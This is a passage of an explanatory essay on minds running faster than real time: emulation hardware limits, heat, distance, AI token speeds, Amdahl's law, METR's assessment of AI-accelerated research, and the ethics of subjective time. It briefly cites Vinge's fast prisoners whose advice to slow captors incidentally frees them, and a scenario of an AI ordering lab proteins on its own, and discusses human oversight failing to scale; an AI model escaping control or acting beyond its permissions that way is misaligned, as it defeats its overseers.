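Feng and colleagues can save much more memory by not storing synapses. Their program can draw each neuron's connections from a random number generator and, whenever the neuron fires, restart the generator from the same seed to get the same connections. In tests, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the original. The method works because the simulated synapses are random and never change. An emulation's synapses would be those of a particular person and would change as the person learned, so the program would have to store them all.

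Spikes also have to cross the network between computers. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits. If each neuron fires 7 times a second, and each spike is sent to only one machine, the network must carry about 22 trillion bits per second at k = 1, and 22 petabits (22 × 10^15 bits) per second at k = 1,000. The network connections in Feng and colleagues' run could together carry about 29 petabits per second, which would be enough. But a neuron's targets may be spread over many machines. If the average spike had to reach 100 of them, the network would limit k to about 13.

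These messages are also too small to send efficiently one at a time. In Feng and colleagues' simulation they averaged 357 bytes, whereas network links work best with packets of several thousand. Sending them separately would use only about 4% of a link's capacity, so the program bundles messages that are going the same way and passes them on in stages. Together with other changes to how spikes travel, this made the whole simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as a version using standard communication software.

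A network takes time to deliver a message even when it carries no other traffic. At 100 times real time (k = 100), which Senk and colleagues say would be desirable for research, a simulated step of 0.1 milliseconds has to finish within one microsecond. A message takes about half a microsecond on a modern supercomputer network and 5 microseconds on an older one. Graphics chips add a delay of at least 2.5 microseconds each time they start a new task. One widely used program starts four tasks per step, so it can't run faster than about k = 10, however little work there is to do.

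Slow signalling between distant brain regions helps a little here, because a spike may not be due at its target until many steps after it leaves. In Feng and colleagues' model, the average delay is 76 steps and the longest is 354. The program sends long-delay spikes early and does other work while they travel. The shortest delay is one step, so engineers would want to keep neurons with short connections on the same chip or on neighbouring ones.

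Senk and colleagues think purpose-built digital machines could plausibly reach k = 100 on the test circuit if they use smaller transistors and communication keeps up. Analog chips are already much faster. One runs at k = 10,000, but only a reduced version of the circuit fits on it.

### Heat

The obvious way to speed up a processor is to raise its clock speed. A digital circuit uses power roughly according to

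P = C × V² × f

where f is the clock speed, V is the voltage and C depends on how much of the circuit switches in each cycle. If only f changed, doubling the speed would double the power. But transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster. If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the speed, power rises with f³, so a chip at double speed uses eight times the power. Two chips at the original speed do the same amount of work for only twice the power.

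For decades, manufacturers got around this by making transistors smaller and lowering their voltage, which kept the power per square millimetre about constant. Senk and colleagues note that this has worked less and less well since transistors shrank below 65 nanometres. Clock speeds have stayed at a few gigahertz, and manufacturers have mostly added more processors to each chip instead. Extra processors help run a mind faster only while there is still work to divide among them.

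Even without higher voltages, a fast mind would use a lot of power. Schöfmann and colleagues measured 13 billionths of a joule per delivery, counting only the chips. A brain with 100 trillion synapses whose neurons fire 3.2 times a second, as in the test circuit, makes 3.2 × 10^14 deliveries per second. At the measured energy per delivery, it would need about 4 megawatts at k = 1 and 4 gigawatts at k = 1,000, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. Senk and colleagues cite estimates that living brains use 19 to 760 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) per delivery, at least 17,000 times less than the chips. A whole human brain runs on about 20 watts.

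The laws of physics would allow much lower consumption than either. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. If each delivery erased 1,000 bits, the minimum for a whole brain would be about a thousandth of a watt at k = 1 and about 900 watts at k = 1,000,000. Computers could in principle use even less by running steps that can be undone, which erase almost nothing, but such circuits waste more energy the faster they run.

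Heat is mainly an engineering problem at present. At k = 1,000, the constraint is paying for the electricity. At much higher speeds, removing the heat becomes difficult because a very fast mind also has to be small.

### Distance

Sandberg notes that signals in optical fibre travel at about 70% of the speed of light, so engineers can't make them much faster. A signal takes 0.48 microseconds to cross a hundred metres of fibre. For a mind running a million times faster than real time (k = 1,000,000), that is about half a subjective second.

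| Length of fibre | Outside time, one way | Subjective time at k = 1,000 | Subjective time at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 0.048 microseconds | 0.048 milliseconds | 0.05 seconds |
| 100 metres | 0.48 microseconds | 0.48 milliseconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 10 kilometres | 48 microseconds | 0.05 seconds | 48 seconds |
| 6,000 kilometres (across the Atlantic) | 29 milliseconds | 29 seconds | 8 hours |

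People in conversation usually leave a gap of about a fifth of a second between turns. If two minds running at k = 1,000 are to experience a gap no longer than that, signals can make the round trip in time only if the minds are within 21 kilometres of each other, so they could be in the same city. At k = 1,000,000 the limit is 21 metres, so they would have to be in the same building. Minds further apart could still write to each other, as minds in London and New York would have to do at either speed.

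The limit is stricter inside a single mind, because its parts constantly exchange signals. Sandberg and Bostrom put the maximum distance between computers that share an emulation at 300 metres for k = 1,000 and 30 centimetres for k = 1,000,000. Fibre would reduce these distances by 30%. A data centre could therefore house a mind at k = 1,000, but a mind at k = 1,000,000 would have to fit in a space the size of a small microwave oven.

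If the machine's width must shrink in proportion to 1/k, its volume shrinks in proportion to 1/k³, while its power grows at least in proportion to k. The heat produced in each cubic centimetre therefore grows at least in proportion to k⁴. Even if engineers matched the brain's efficiency, which is far beyond anything they can do now, the 30-centimetre box would give off 20 megawatts at k = 1,000,000. Removing that heat would take about 96 litres of cooling water per second, with each litre warming by 50°C. Engineers might manage that, but at k = 10,000,000 each cubic centimetre would produce ten thousand times as much heat.

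### How fast ordinary matter could compute

In his 2018 paper, Sandberg also concludes that current computers switch about 100,000 times slower than ordinary matter allows. Above roughly 10^15 changes of state per second, each change involves more energy than the chemical bonds holding the material together, and the device starts to break up. Some electronic and optical devices already switch in about a picosecond, a trillionth of a second.

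Heat and distance together would stop an emulation long before its switches reached their limit. If each step of a digital brain model needs a chain of 30 operations, a 3-gigahertz processor can't take it beyond k = 10,000. Switches 100,000 times faster would raise that limit to a billion, but a mind at that speed would have to fit within 0.3 millimetres. The memory might just fit, since a diamond cube of that width contains about 5 × 10^18 atoms, or about 74 for every bit in Sandberg and Bostrom's model of each neuron's spikes. The heat would be unmanageable, because even at Landauer's minimum, with 1,000 bits erased per delivery, a machine the size of a grain of sand would have to get rid of almost a megawatt.

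Sandberg gives one bound that applies to any matter. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system can change from one distinguishable state to another, and the more energy the system has, the faster it can change. A one-kilogram computer that used all its mass as energy for computation could do 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Its contents would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang, so the bound is of little use for estimating what anyone could build.

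### The top cheap speed

The cost of running an emulation would start to rise faster than its speed long before the speed reached a physical limit. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls the speed where this begins the "top cheap speed." Below it, cost is roughly proportional to speed, because operators can speed up the emulation by dividing the brain among more processors. Eventually there is little left to divide, or sending messages between processors takes longer than the computation. Going faster then requires higher voltages or special hardware.

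Researchers have already gone past this point with the test circuit. On the cluster of ordinary computers in a 2018 study that Senk and colleagues review, the most energy-efficient run used three machines and the fastest used twelve. The fastest run was 1.9 times as fast as the most efficient one but used 1.7 times as much energy for each delivery.

Running a mind very slowly is poor value for a different reason, which is that it needs as much memory as a fast one. If memory costs m per hour and processing costs c per hour at k = 1, each subjective hour costs

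c + m ÷ k

The second term is small at high speeds and very large at low ones. Suppose a mind needs 10^18 operations per second and 8,000 terabytes of memory, and memory costs $5,000 per terabyte. At the 2020 price Carlsmith gives, the processors for k = 1 cost $100 million. The memory costs $40 million.

| k | Memory | Processors | Hardware cost divided by k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $40 million | $1 million | $4,100 million |
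| 0.1 | $40 million | $10 million | $500 million |
| 1 | $40 million | $100 million | $140 million |
| 10 | $40 million | $1 billion | $104 million |
| 100 | $40 million | $10 billion | $100.4 million |

Each subjective hour costs about 40 times as much at k = 0.01 as at k = 10. Someone who wanted a cheap life in the far future might therefore do better to run at k = 1 for a while and then stay switched off for a long time, with their memory copied to something cheaper.

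Hardware that keeps memory beside the processors may leave little choice of speed. The test circuit needs at least four Graphcore chips to hold it, so running it more slowly wouldn't free any of them for other work. Adding four more chips makes it slower. For that circuit on those chips, k = 22.7 is both the fastest speed and the best value.

Sandberg fitted curves to past growth in computing per dollar and estimated a 95% probability that it would improve at least another 100,000-fold. If most of that improvement comes from cheaper processors instead of faster ones, many more people could afford to run at the top cheap speed, but the speed itself would stay about the same.

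### How fast AI models write

Language models are the nearest thing we have to fast artificial minds, and their speed is easy to measure. In 2026, OpenAI released a model that writes about 1,000 tokens per second, compared with 65 for earlier flagship models. It runs on specialised chips from Cerebras, which, like Graphcore's, keep memory and processors close together.

Memory matters here for much the same reason as in brain simulations. To write each token, the computer has to read the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Suppose the weights in use take up 100 gigabytes and an ordinary data-centre chip can read 8,000 gigabytes per second. Reading them once takes 12.5 milliseconds, so the chip can't write more than 80 tokens per second for a single user, however quickly it does arithmetic.

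The chip can write for many users at once, though, because a single pass through the weights can produce one token for each of them. If the chip must also read half a gigabyte of stored conversation per user, a pass for 100 users takes about 19 milliseconds. Each user then gets 53 tokens per second, a third fewer than a user served alone, but the chip writes 5,300 in total, 67 times as many as it would for one user. A company can therefore lower the cost of text by serving more users at once, or produce it faster by serving fewer or buying chips with faster memory. But holding the 100 gigabytes of weights in the fast memory on Graphcore's chips would take more than 100 chips.

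Language models can share hardware because their weights normally stay fixed while people use them. Emulations couldn't share it so easily. A hundred copies of one person would start with identical synapses, but each copy's would change as it learned, so the computer would soon have to read a hundred different sets.

For an emulation, k is how many times faster it runs than a living brain going through the same steps. A language model has no biological original and no time step that stands for a fraction of a millisecond, so no speed counts as real time for it. Its output can still be compared with human speech, which runs at around 150 words a minute, or a little over three tokens per second. Generating 65 tokens per second is about 20 times as fast as speech, and generating 1,000 is about 300 times as fast, but these ratios aren't values of k in the sense that applies to an emulation.

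Speech is also a poor measure of how fast a person thinks. We can recognise a face or catch a ball without saying a word, while a language model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers a question. Models also differ in how many tokens they need. A model that writes 65 tokens per second and needs 650 to solve a problem will finish in ten seconds, but one that writes 1,000 per second and needs 20,000 will take twenty.

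## Whether faster thinking gets more done

Even if engineers build hardware that runs a mind at k = 1,000 and a simulated world that keeps up with it, some critics doubt that the mind would get a year's work done in each subjective year, because work requires more than thinking time.

### A thousand years of a dog's life

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. At k = 1,000,000, the thousand years would take less than nine hours, and the dog would presumably still lack human insight. Vinge called a human-level mind that only thinks faster "weakly" superhuman, and he thought strong superhumanity would take more than speed.

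The example shows that time can't replace every kind of ability, but extra time could still help a human mind a great deal. Dogs have lived beside people for well over ten thousand years without making any progress toward algebra. In the same period, people with much the same brains as their ancestors invented writing, mathematics and computers, mostly by recording what they learned and building on it.

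Records don't help a mind that can't use them. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on Gwern's website, suggests that an ant with billions of years and "galaxies of notebooks" could perhaps understand human civilisation, though the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than the ant, and somebody would first have to set the ant up to use them well. There may be ideas as far beyond us as algebra is beyond a dog, and a higher k wouldn't help us reach them.

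Many other problems are hard for people but within their reach. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly alone, before announcing a proof in 1993. At k = 1,000, those seven years of work would take two and a half days. A referee then found a gap in the proof, which Wiles and a former student needed about another year to repair. A fast mathematician would therefore also want critics who run at the same speed.

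Vinge himself thought weak superhumanity would matter. He asked readers to imagine being locked up by captors who think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoners could, within a few years of their own time, come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set them free. Each of those years would last 32 seconds for the captors.

### Experiments that take calendar time

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, made a different objection in *Thinkism* (2008), his word for the belief that we can solve problems just by thinking about them cleverly enough. He was responding to a scenario in which a new AI works out how to design proteins within hours, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine.

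Kelly argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading everything ever published and thinking it over, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Researchers have to get it from experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years, however fast the experimenter thinks. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Kelly expects that we will be able to simulate a cell at high speed, but researchers would have to test the simulation against real cells, which live at their usual pace. He thinks a superhuman AI would speed up science but wouldn't make discoveries instant.

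He is right that a fast mind can't make a cell work faster. How much this matters depends on how long the experiments take compared with the thinking.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to a fast mind. Suppose that a task takes one year at human speed, and that a share p of the year goes on thinking, reading, writing and anything else that speeds up with the mind. At speedup k, that share takes p ÷ k years. The rest, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The whole task is therefore faster by a factor of

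S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

If p is 0.5 and k is 1,000,000, S is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.0000005), or almost 2. As k rises, S approaches 1 ÷ (1 − p) but never exceeds it.

| Share that speeds up (p) | S at k = 10 | S at k = 1,000 | S at k = 1,000,000 | A task that might be near this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | A biology project that spends half its time growing cells |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 | Writing software that other people have to test |
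| 0.999 | 9.9 | 500 | 999 | Proving a theorem or writing a novel |

The shares are rough guesses, and some tasks would speed up less than any of these. If patient trials take eight of the ten years needed to develop a drug, p is 0.2 and S can't exceed 1.25. Kelly had this kind of case in mind. For a theorem, the slow part might be one day in a thousand, spent waiting for colleagues to answer letters.

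S reaches half its maximum when k = p ÷ (1 − p), which is 9 for the software and 999 for the theorem. Beyond that speed, no increase in k can double S, so an employer would have less and less reason to pay for more speed.

### Getting round the slow part

Amdahl's law assumes that a fast mind does a task the same way a slow one does. But a fast mind can plan far more in the same amount of time, and a better plan may need fewer experiments.

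Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 blood samples contains a virus, and that a test takes a week. Testing the samples one at a time could take almost 20 years. If we instead mix half of them together and test the mixture, we learn which half contains the virus, and we can keep halving that group until we find the sample, which takes ten weeks. We can also find it in one week by numbering the samples in binary, with ten digits each, and testing ten mixtures at once. The first mixture contains every sample whose first digit is 1, the second every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each result gives one digit of the infected sample's number.

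Thinking alone has cut the time needed to get the answer by a factor of about a thousand, but no amount of thinking will cut it to less than a week. A person at k = 1 could also come up with this plan in an afternoon, so a fast mind has an advantage only where good plans take much longer to find.

Simulation can replace some experiments. Vinge compared it to the advantage people have over natural selection, which tests designs by letting animals live or die. People can test possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that could run such tests at much higher speeds to bring an equally great change.

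Protein structures are a good test of this, since Kelly's scenario depended on them. Finding the shape of a single protein in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments do, and much faster. However, it had learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured in the previous half-century. So a computer can often save us the next experiment when earlier ones have supplied enough data, but Kelly's argument still applies where they haven't. (Simulating a whole laboratory from basic physics may take far more computing than the mind does.)

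A fast mind can also work on other things while it waits. The software project with p = 0.9, which takes a year at human speed, takes 37 days at k = 1,000, but the mind spends only about eight hours of that working on it. In the remaining time it could work on 111 similar projects and finish all 112 in the same 37 days. Amdahl's law limits how soon each project can finish, but it doesn't limit how many the mind can complete. However, each project needs its own testers, so the outside world would have to supply 112 times as many.

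### The time chamber and the emulation

Gwern considered these limits in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, which describes a sealed chamber where a year passes for every day outside. Apart from the hardships of living there, the chamber is of little use because so few tasks are self-contained. Google could send in its Android programmers and get a year's worth of new code the next day, but other people would still have to review the code, test it in the real world and deliver it to customers. A medical researcher inside couldn't run a trial on patients. Even combining the results of published studies would be difficult, since papers often leave out numbers that the researcher has to request from their authors.

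Gwern thinks the chamber would mostly suit people who need to beat a competitor. A hedge fund might pay millions to give its analysts a year's head start, if they could take all the data they needed with them. Pure mathematicians could work there too, but a proof is seldom urgent enough to be worth the price.

The chamber has one advantage over a fast emulation, because it speeds up matter as well as people. Gwern suggests using it to age cheese, to study ageing in primates, or to test whether a disc designed to last 10,000 years really does, while about 27 years pass outside. Running a mind faster on a computer does not speed up these slow physical processes, which are the ones Kelly had in mind.

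Gwern nevertheless expects an emulation at the same speed to be much more useful, mainly because it stays in contact with the outside world and can switch to another job while it waits for an answer.

Gwern even uses Amdahl's law to argue in favour of fast minds. Suppose a person spends one hour deciding what a program should do, and the program then runs for nine hours. If the program becomes a thousand times faster, the job takes an hour and 32 seconds. Speeding up the program further can save at most those 32 seconds, so saving much more time requires speeding up the person. Gwern concludes that as software tools improve, employers will face growing pressure to replace the people who use them with faster minds.

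### Deciding on little data

Sandberg warns that fast decisions may not be better, because they may rest on little data. Sensors and motors don't speed up with the thinker. Once computing is fast enough, how soon a mind can decide is limited by how much uncertainty it will accept.

Suppose an astronomer is measuring a star's brightness, and an average of 10,000 particles of light from it reach the telescope every second. The number that arrive varies by chance, typically by about the square root of the number expected. After one second the astronomer has counted about 10,000, give or take 100, so the estimate is accurate to about 1%. A mind at k = 1,000 that observes for one subjective second counts about ten particles, give or take three, so its estimate could easily be wrong by a third. To match the astronomer's accuracy, it has to wait for the full outside second, which is almost 17 subjective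 minutes.

But the fast mind can wait for the same evidence as the astronomer instead of deciding early, and use the 17 minutes to plan what to do about each possible result. Sandberg's example of airbags shows how this can work. An airbag's control unit has 15 to 30 milliseconds from the start of a crash to decide whether to fire, and electronics could already decide that fast in the early 1970s. Faster chips have since helped mostly by making the decision more sophisticated.

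Waiting is harder when somebody else might act first. In 2013 the Israeli military posted a tweet about the 1973 Yom Kippur War, and oil prices jumped. Sandberg explains that trading programs have to react too quickly to check whether a report means what it seems to. If several fast minds compete in a market like this, each may have to act on weak evidence even though all would do better by waiting.

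### What has happened in AI research

AI models now write most of the code at several leading AI companies, but people still make many of the important decisions. These companies' experience is some evidence of what happens to research when part of the work becomes much faster.

On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that figure very uncertain.

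Employees reported much larger gains in their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report that May, METR (2026) had criticised the sample size and the framing of questions in a similar survey.

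We can use Amdahl's law to see how the two figures might fit together. Suppose for simplicity that AI caused the whole doubling. If it really made part of the work 12 times faster, that part must have taken up about 55% of the original time, and the company could never go more than 2.2 times as fast as before without speeding up the rest. If the true gain on that part was only threefold, the part must have taken up 75% of the time, and the limit is four times the original speed. After an overall doubling, the company could therefore be close to its limit or at only half of it.

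METR saw no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, according to the report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that explaining exactly what was behind the speedup could show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post.

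METR warns that Anthropic's index of test scores may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the estimated doubling too high. The estimate could also be too low if automating more of the research speeds up progress further.

Whatever its exact value, the figure is evidence about faster work, not faster minds, because the people at Anthropic still think at k = 1. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at the same time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026, so much of the gain may come from having many workers instead of fast ones. The agents also have different strengths from human researchers. An emulated researcher at k = 12 would speed up the reading, planning and judgement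 as well as the coding, so p would be higher. However, AI research is an unusually favourable case because its experiments run on computers, while a biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow.

METR (2026) ran a two-hour exercise that March to look at what would slow its own staff down. Three researchers planned their work as if they had AIs that could complete tasks that take a person about 200 hours. Research seemed to go roughly three times faster than usual. The imagined AIs carried out ideas almost as soon as the researchers had them, so the researchers spent most of their time understanding the results or checking the work.

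Computing power is another possible bottleneck, since a company has a limited number of chips to test ideas on. Suppose it can run one experiment a day, and a researcher at k = 1 has one idea a day. At k = 50, the researcher has 50 ideas a day to choose from. If the value of ideas follows a bell curve and the researcher always picks the best one, the chosen experiment will on average be 2.2 standard deviations better than a typical one. At k = 1,000,000, it will be 4.9 standard deviations better. Thinking 20,000 times faster only about doubles the improvement, and the gain is smaller if the researcher is a poor judge of ideas.

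The AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines three AI companies with the same computing power. NormalCorp is an ordinary one. SlowCorp has fewer and less able staff, who get only about a week of working time for each year that NormalCorp's staff get. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp, all world-class, and they get 50 times as much working time. If we think NormalCorp would make progress about ten times faster than SlowCorp, we should expect AutomatedCorp to be at least ten times faster than NormalCorp. The author's best guess is about 20 times.

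But the two steps may not be equivalent. Chips, websites and deliveries all seem 50 times faster to SlowCorp's staff than to NormalCorp's, and 50 times slower to AutomatedCorp's. Each extra hour of thought may also be worth less than the one before. Even if we attribute AutomatedCorp's whole advantage to speed, Amdahl's law gives a p of about 0.92 for a tenfold gain and 0.97 for a twentyfold one. Raising k from 50 to 1,000,000 would then increase the tenfold gain only to 12 and the twentyfold gain to 33.

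## What is owed to minds that run fast

An emulated researcher at k = 1,000 who does a year's work overnight has also lived a year overnight. If that year was miserable, the people running the computer have put somebody through either a year of misery or about nine hours of it, depending on whether subjective time or real time matters morally.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) propose in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that where the length of an experience matters in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They state this principle without arguing for it, as an example of the kind of rule we would need for minds that run fast. By subjective duration they mean subjective time, not how long the experience feels or how long the mind estimates it to be.

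The table applies the principle to a mind at k = 1,000.

| Case | Counted in subjective time | Counted by the outside clock |
|---|---|---|
| A headache that lasts one subjective hour | 1 hour | 3.6 seconds |
| Distress that lasts one outside hour | 42 days | 1 hour |
| A prison sentence of four subjective years | 4 years | 35 hours |
| A prison sentence of four outside years | 4,000 years | 4 years |

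Bostrom and Yudkowsky also ask whether a fast AI's pain is more urgent than a human's. Suppose a technician needs ten minutes to help either one. Helping the human first would make an emulation at k = 1,000 suffer for an extra subjective week, while helping the emulation first would make the human suffer for an extra ten minutes, so the principle puts the emulation first. In practice, though, the technician could pause the emulation and help the human first without adding to the emulation's suffering.

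### Reasons for counting subjective time

In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom argues for a similar rule for desires instead of pains, under which a desire's weight is proportional to how long somebody holds it, other things being equal. He imagines that Alice and Bob each live for two hours, and that somebody will later paint a wall. Alice wants it yellow throughout her life. Bob wants it blue for an hour and then green for an hour. If we divide their lives into one-minute segments and weight each one equally, yellow gets 120 units, while blue and green get 60 each.

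Bostrom measures how long a mind has held a desire in subjective time. If outside time counted, an emulation could give any of its desires as much weight as it liked by arranging a long enough pause. A man who wanted to be king could strengthen his claim by sleeping dreamlessly for many millennia, which Bostrom finds absurd. He then points out that we can think of a slow emulation as a fast one that pauses after every clock cycle, so its desires should also gain weight more slowly. The comparison works less well for a chip built from slower parts, which is busy the whole time.

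Like the example of Simone's simulated lives, Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) relies on the intuition that pains which feel exactly alike must be equally bad. The post also suggests that the clock still seems to matter because we can describe ten minutes of pain as ten one-minute pains, and ten are surely worse than five. But this assumes that every minute on the clock contains the same amount of pain, which is the point in dispute.

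Intuitions about whole lives conflict. *The Value of Time* (2015) describes God offering an unborn person the same life in either of two universes, one of which runs a trillion times faster. Eighty years in the faster universe would take about 2.5 milliseconds, measured in the slower one. It seems odd that a difference nobody could detect would make the life much worse, yet a life that ends in a blink also seems bad. Someone might also prefer a second of torture that feels like an hour to a full hour of it, because it would end sooner. The post suggests that these reactions come from different views of time. Wanting to get past a pain quickly makes sense if time really flows, but getting past it sooner may be no improvement if past and future events are as real as events in other places.

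### Large claims on resources

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, work out the possible political and economic consequences. They call a being a super-beneficiary if it gets far more wellbeing from resources than any human can. They list nine ways a digital mind might become one, including high speed.

An emulation could buy ten years of life in each calendar year, which a human billionaire can't do, even with better doctors. At the hardware prices used earlier, running at k = 10 costs 7.4 times as much as running at k = 1, for ten times as much life. Shulman and Bostrom expect the gains to stay roughly proportional to spending until the speed nears the technology's limit.

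Claims based on speed also avoid a common objection. Many people think we should benefit those who already exist but have no duty to create more happy people. A government that held this view could refuse to pay for a million new digital minds, but it would have more trouble refusing a faster computer to an existing emulation, because the extra years would go to that emulation. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom mix up individuals who outweigh a human with groups that outweigh humans by their numbers. That is a fair criticism of their discussion of copying, but speed does increase what one individual can gain.

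Shulman and Bostrom conclude that if everybody's wellbeing counts equally and nothing else matters, we ought to give all our resources to super-beneficiaries, even if humanity dies out. Most moral theories don't demand this, but ordinary policies could still become very expensive for humans. If a state handed out a basic income wherever it did the most good, it might pay for a year of a digital mind's life instead of a day of a human's.

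"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" suggests a compromise in which super-beneficiaries, digital minds that gain far more wellbeing from resources than humans do, get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. For someone who wants the most total wellbeing, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. The paper argues that it could also be at least 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. That depends on the size of the increase, since total wealth would have to grow 10,000-fold for humanity's 0.01% to equal everything it has today. Humans would also have to trust the super-beneficiaries to keep the deal, and minds running at k = 1,000 times real time would have a thousand subjective years to reconsider it in every calendar year.

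Mogensen denies that feeling longer makes a pain worse in itself, and he thinks Shulman and Bostrom rely on the intuition that it does. Strictly, they count subjective time, which Bostrom distinguishes from how long an interval feels. So they could accept Mogensen's argument about felt duration, but they would still need to explain why a simulated hour should count for more than the 3.6 seconds it takes to run.

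Suppose that no such reason exists and the outside clock is the right measure. An emulation that enjoys itself for a calendar year then gains no more from its pleasure at k = 1,000 than at k = 1, and the special claim based on speed mostly disappears. The emulation would keep any claims it had on other grounds, such as being cheaper to support than a human or capable of more intense pleasure. Lying to it or killing it would still wrong it, however quickly that happened. If an operator deleted a friend the emulation had known for 30 subjective years, the emulation would lose a friend of 30 years, even though at k = 1,000 the friendship had lasted only eleven days by the outside clock.

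Nor does doubt about the principle make a fast mind's distress negligible. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that subjective time is the right measure and a 90% chance that clock time is. If we average the two, an outside hour of distress at k = 1,000 counts as

0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 ≈ 101 hours

or just over four days. But the same method gives slow minds a large claim too. At k = 1/1,000, an hour-long headache takes 42 days outside, and on average it counts as about 38 days. Philosophers disagree about whether we should average over moral theories like this, partly because a small chance of a very large number can dominate the result.

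### Suffering that nobody outside notices

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that trains an emulation called Emma to be safe and useful. Its engineers test her in virtual worlds that she believes are real, erase her memory, and alter her brain model when she makes choices they dislike. Some of the training makes her feel stress or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought. Software does most of this work. One stage lasts about ten million subjective years for Emma and just under two years in the outside world.

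They list ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs Emma, including deception, confinement, exploitation and the infliction of suffering. They don't predict that a typical emulation would experience all ten. Most would also be wrong at k = 1, but at higher speeds, far more of each can happen before anyone reconsiders.

If a single copy of Emma lived through all those years in sequence, k would be at least five million, and an engineer who took a half-hour lunch would miss about 285 years of her life. Current processors could not come close to that speed, but 5,000 copies at k = 1,000 would live through the same total. The two arrangements involve equal suffering if it is measured in subjective time, but by the outside clock the copies suffer for a combined total of up to 10,000 years and the single Emma for two.

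Human supervision doesn't scale well either. At k = 1,000, an emulation that runs around the clock has a thousand hours of experience every hour. Watching all of it at normal speed would take a thousand people at any one time, or about 4,200 people working 40-hour weeks. The company could use software to monitor the emulation for signs of distress and pause it when they appear. Pausing is harmless and costs the company little, so many false alarms would be acceptable. The software would still miss distress that doesn't show, which would be more likely if the company trained its emulations to seem cheerful.

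The company might try to compensate for the harm with a pleasant retirement. At k = 1,000, a century of it would take only 36.5 days of real time. Bradley and Saad doubt this would be enough, and cite the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's point that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. A later copy's happiness also doesn't benefit earlier copies that the company deleted.

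Operators could isolate a mind without meaning any harm, just by going home and leaving it running alone. The Nelson Mandela Rules, the United Nations' standards for the treatment of prisoners, prohibit solitary confinement for more than 15 consecutive days. An emulation would pass that limit in 22 minutes at k = 1,000, and in 1.3 seconds at k = 1,000,000. If subjective time is what counts, leaving an emulation running alone should require at least as much justification as solitary confinement does. Operators could avoid the problem by giving the mind company or by pausing it before they leave.

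### Accelerated punishment

In August 2013 an English court gave life sentences, with a minimum of 30 years, to the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old they had starved and beaten. In *Enhanced punishment*, the philosopher Rebecca Roache discussed how technology could make such sentences more severe. One way was to extend the prisoner's life, because some people seem to escape their punishment by dying, as she later explained in Pacific Standard's *Radical Life Extension and Time-Slowing Drugs*. Another was to upload a criminal's mind and run it a million times faster, so that it could serve a 1,000-year sentence in about eight and a half hours. In a passage that Uproxx quotes, she noted that this would be much cheaper for the taxpayer than extending a prisoner's life.

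The idea drew wide attention after an interview in Aeon magazine the following March, and much of the reaction was hostile. *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, a reply on Practical Ethics, the blog where Roache had written, took her to approve of developing the technology. The New Atlantis complained that she gave detailed reasons for the punishments and only cursory, practical reasons against them. Roache answered, "There's a difference between considering the ethics of an idea and endorsing it", and added a note to the original post saying that she didn't advocate these methods. In a clarification that Afflictor reproduces, she wrote that it isn't clear whether a sentence of several hundred years would be more or less severe than a present life sentence.

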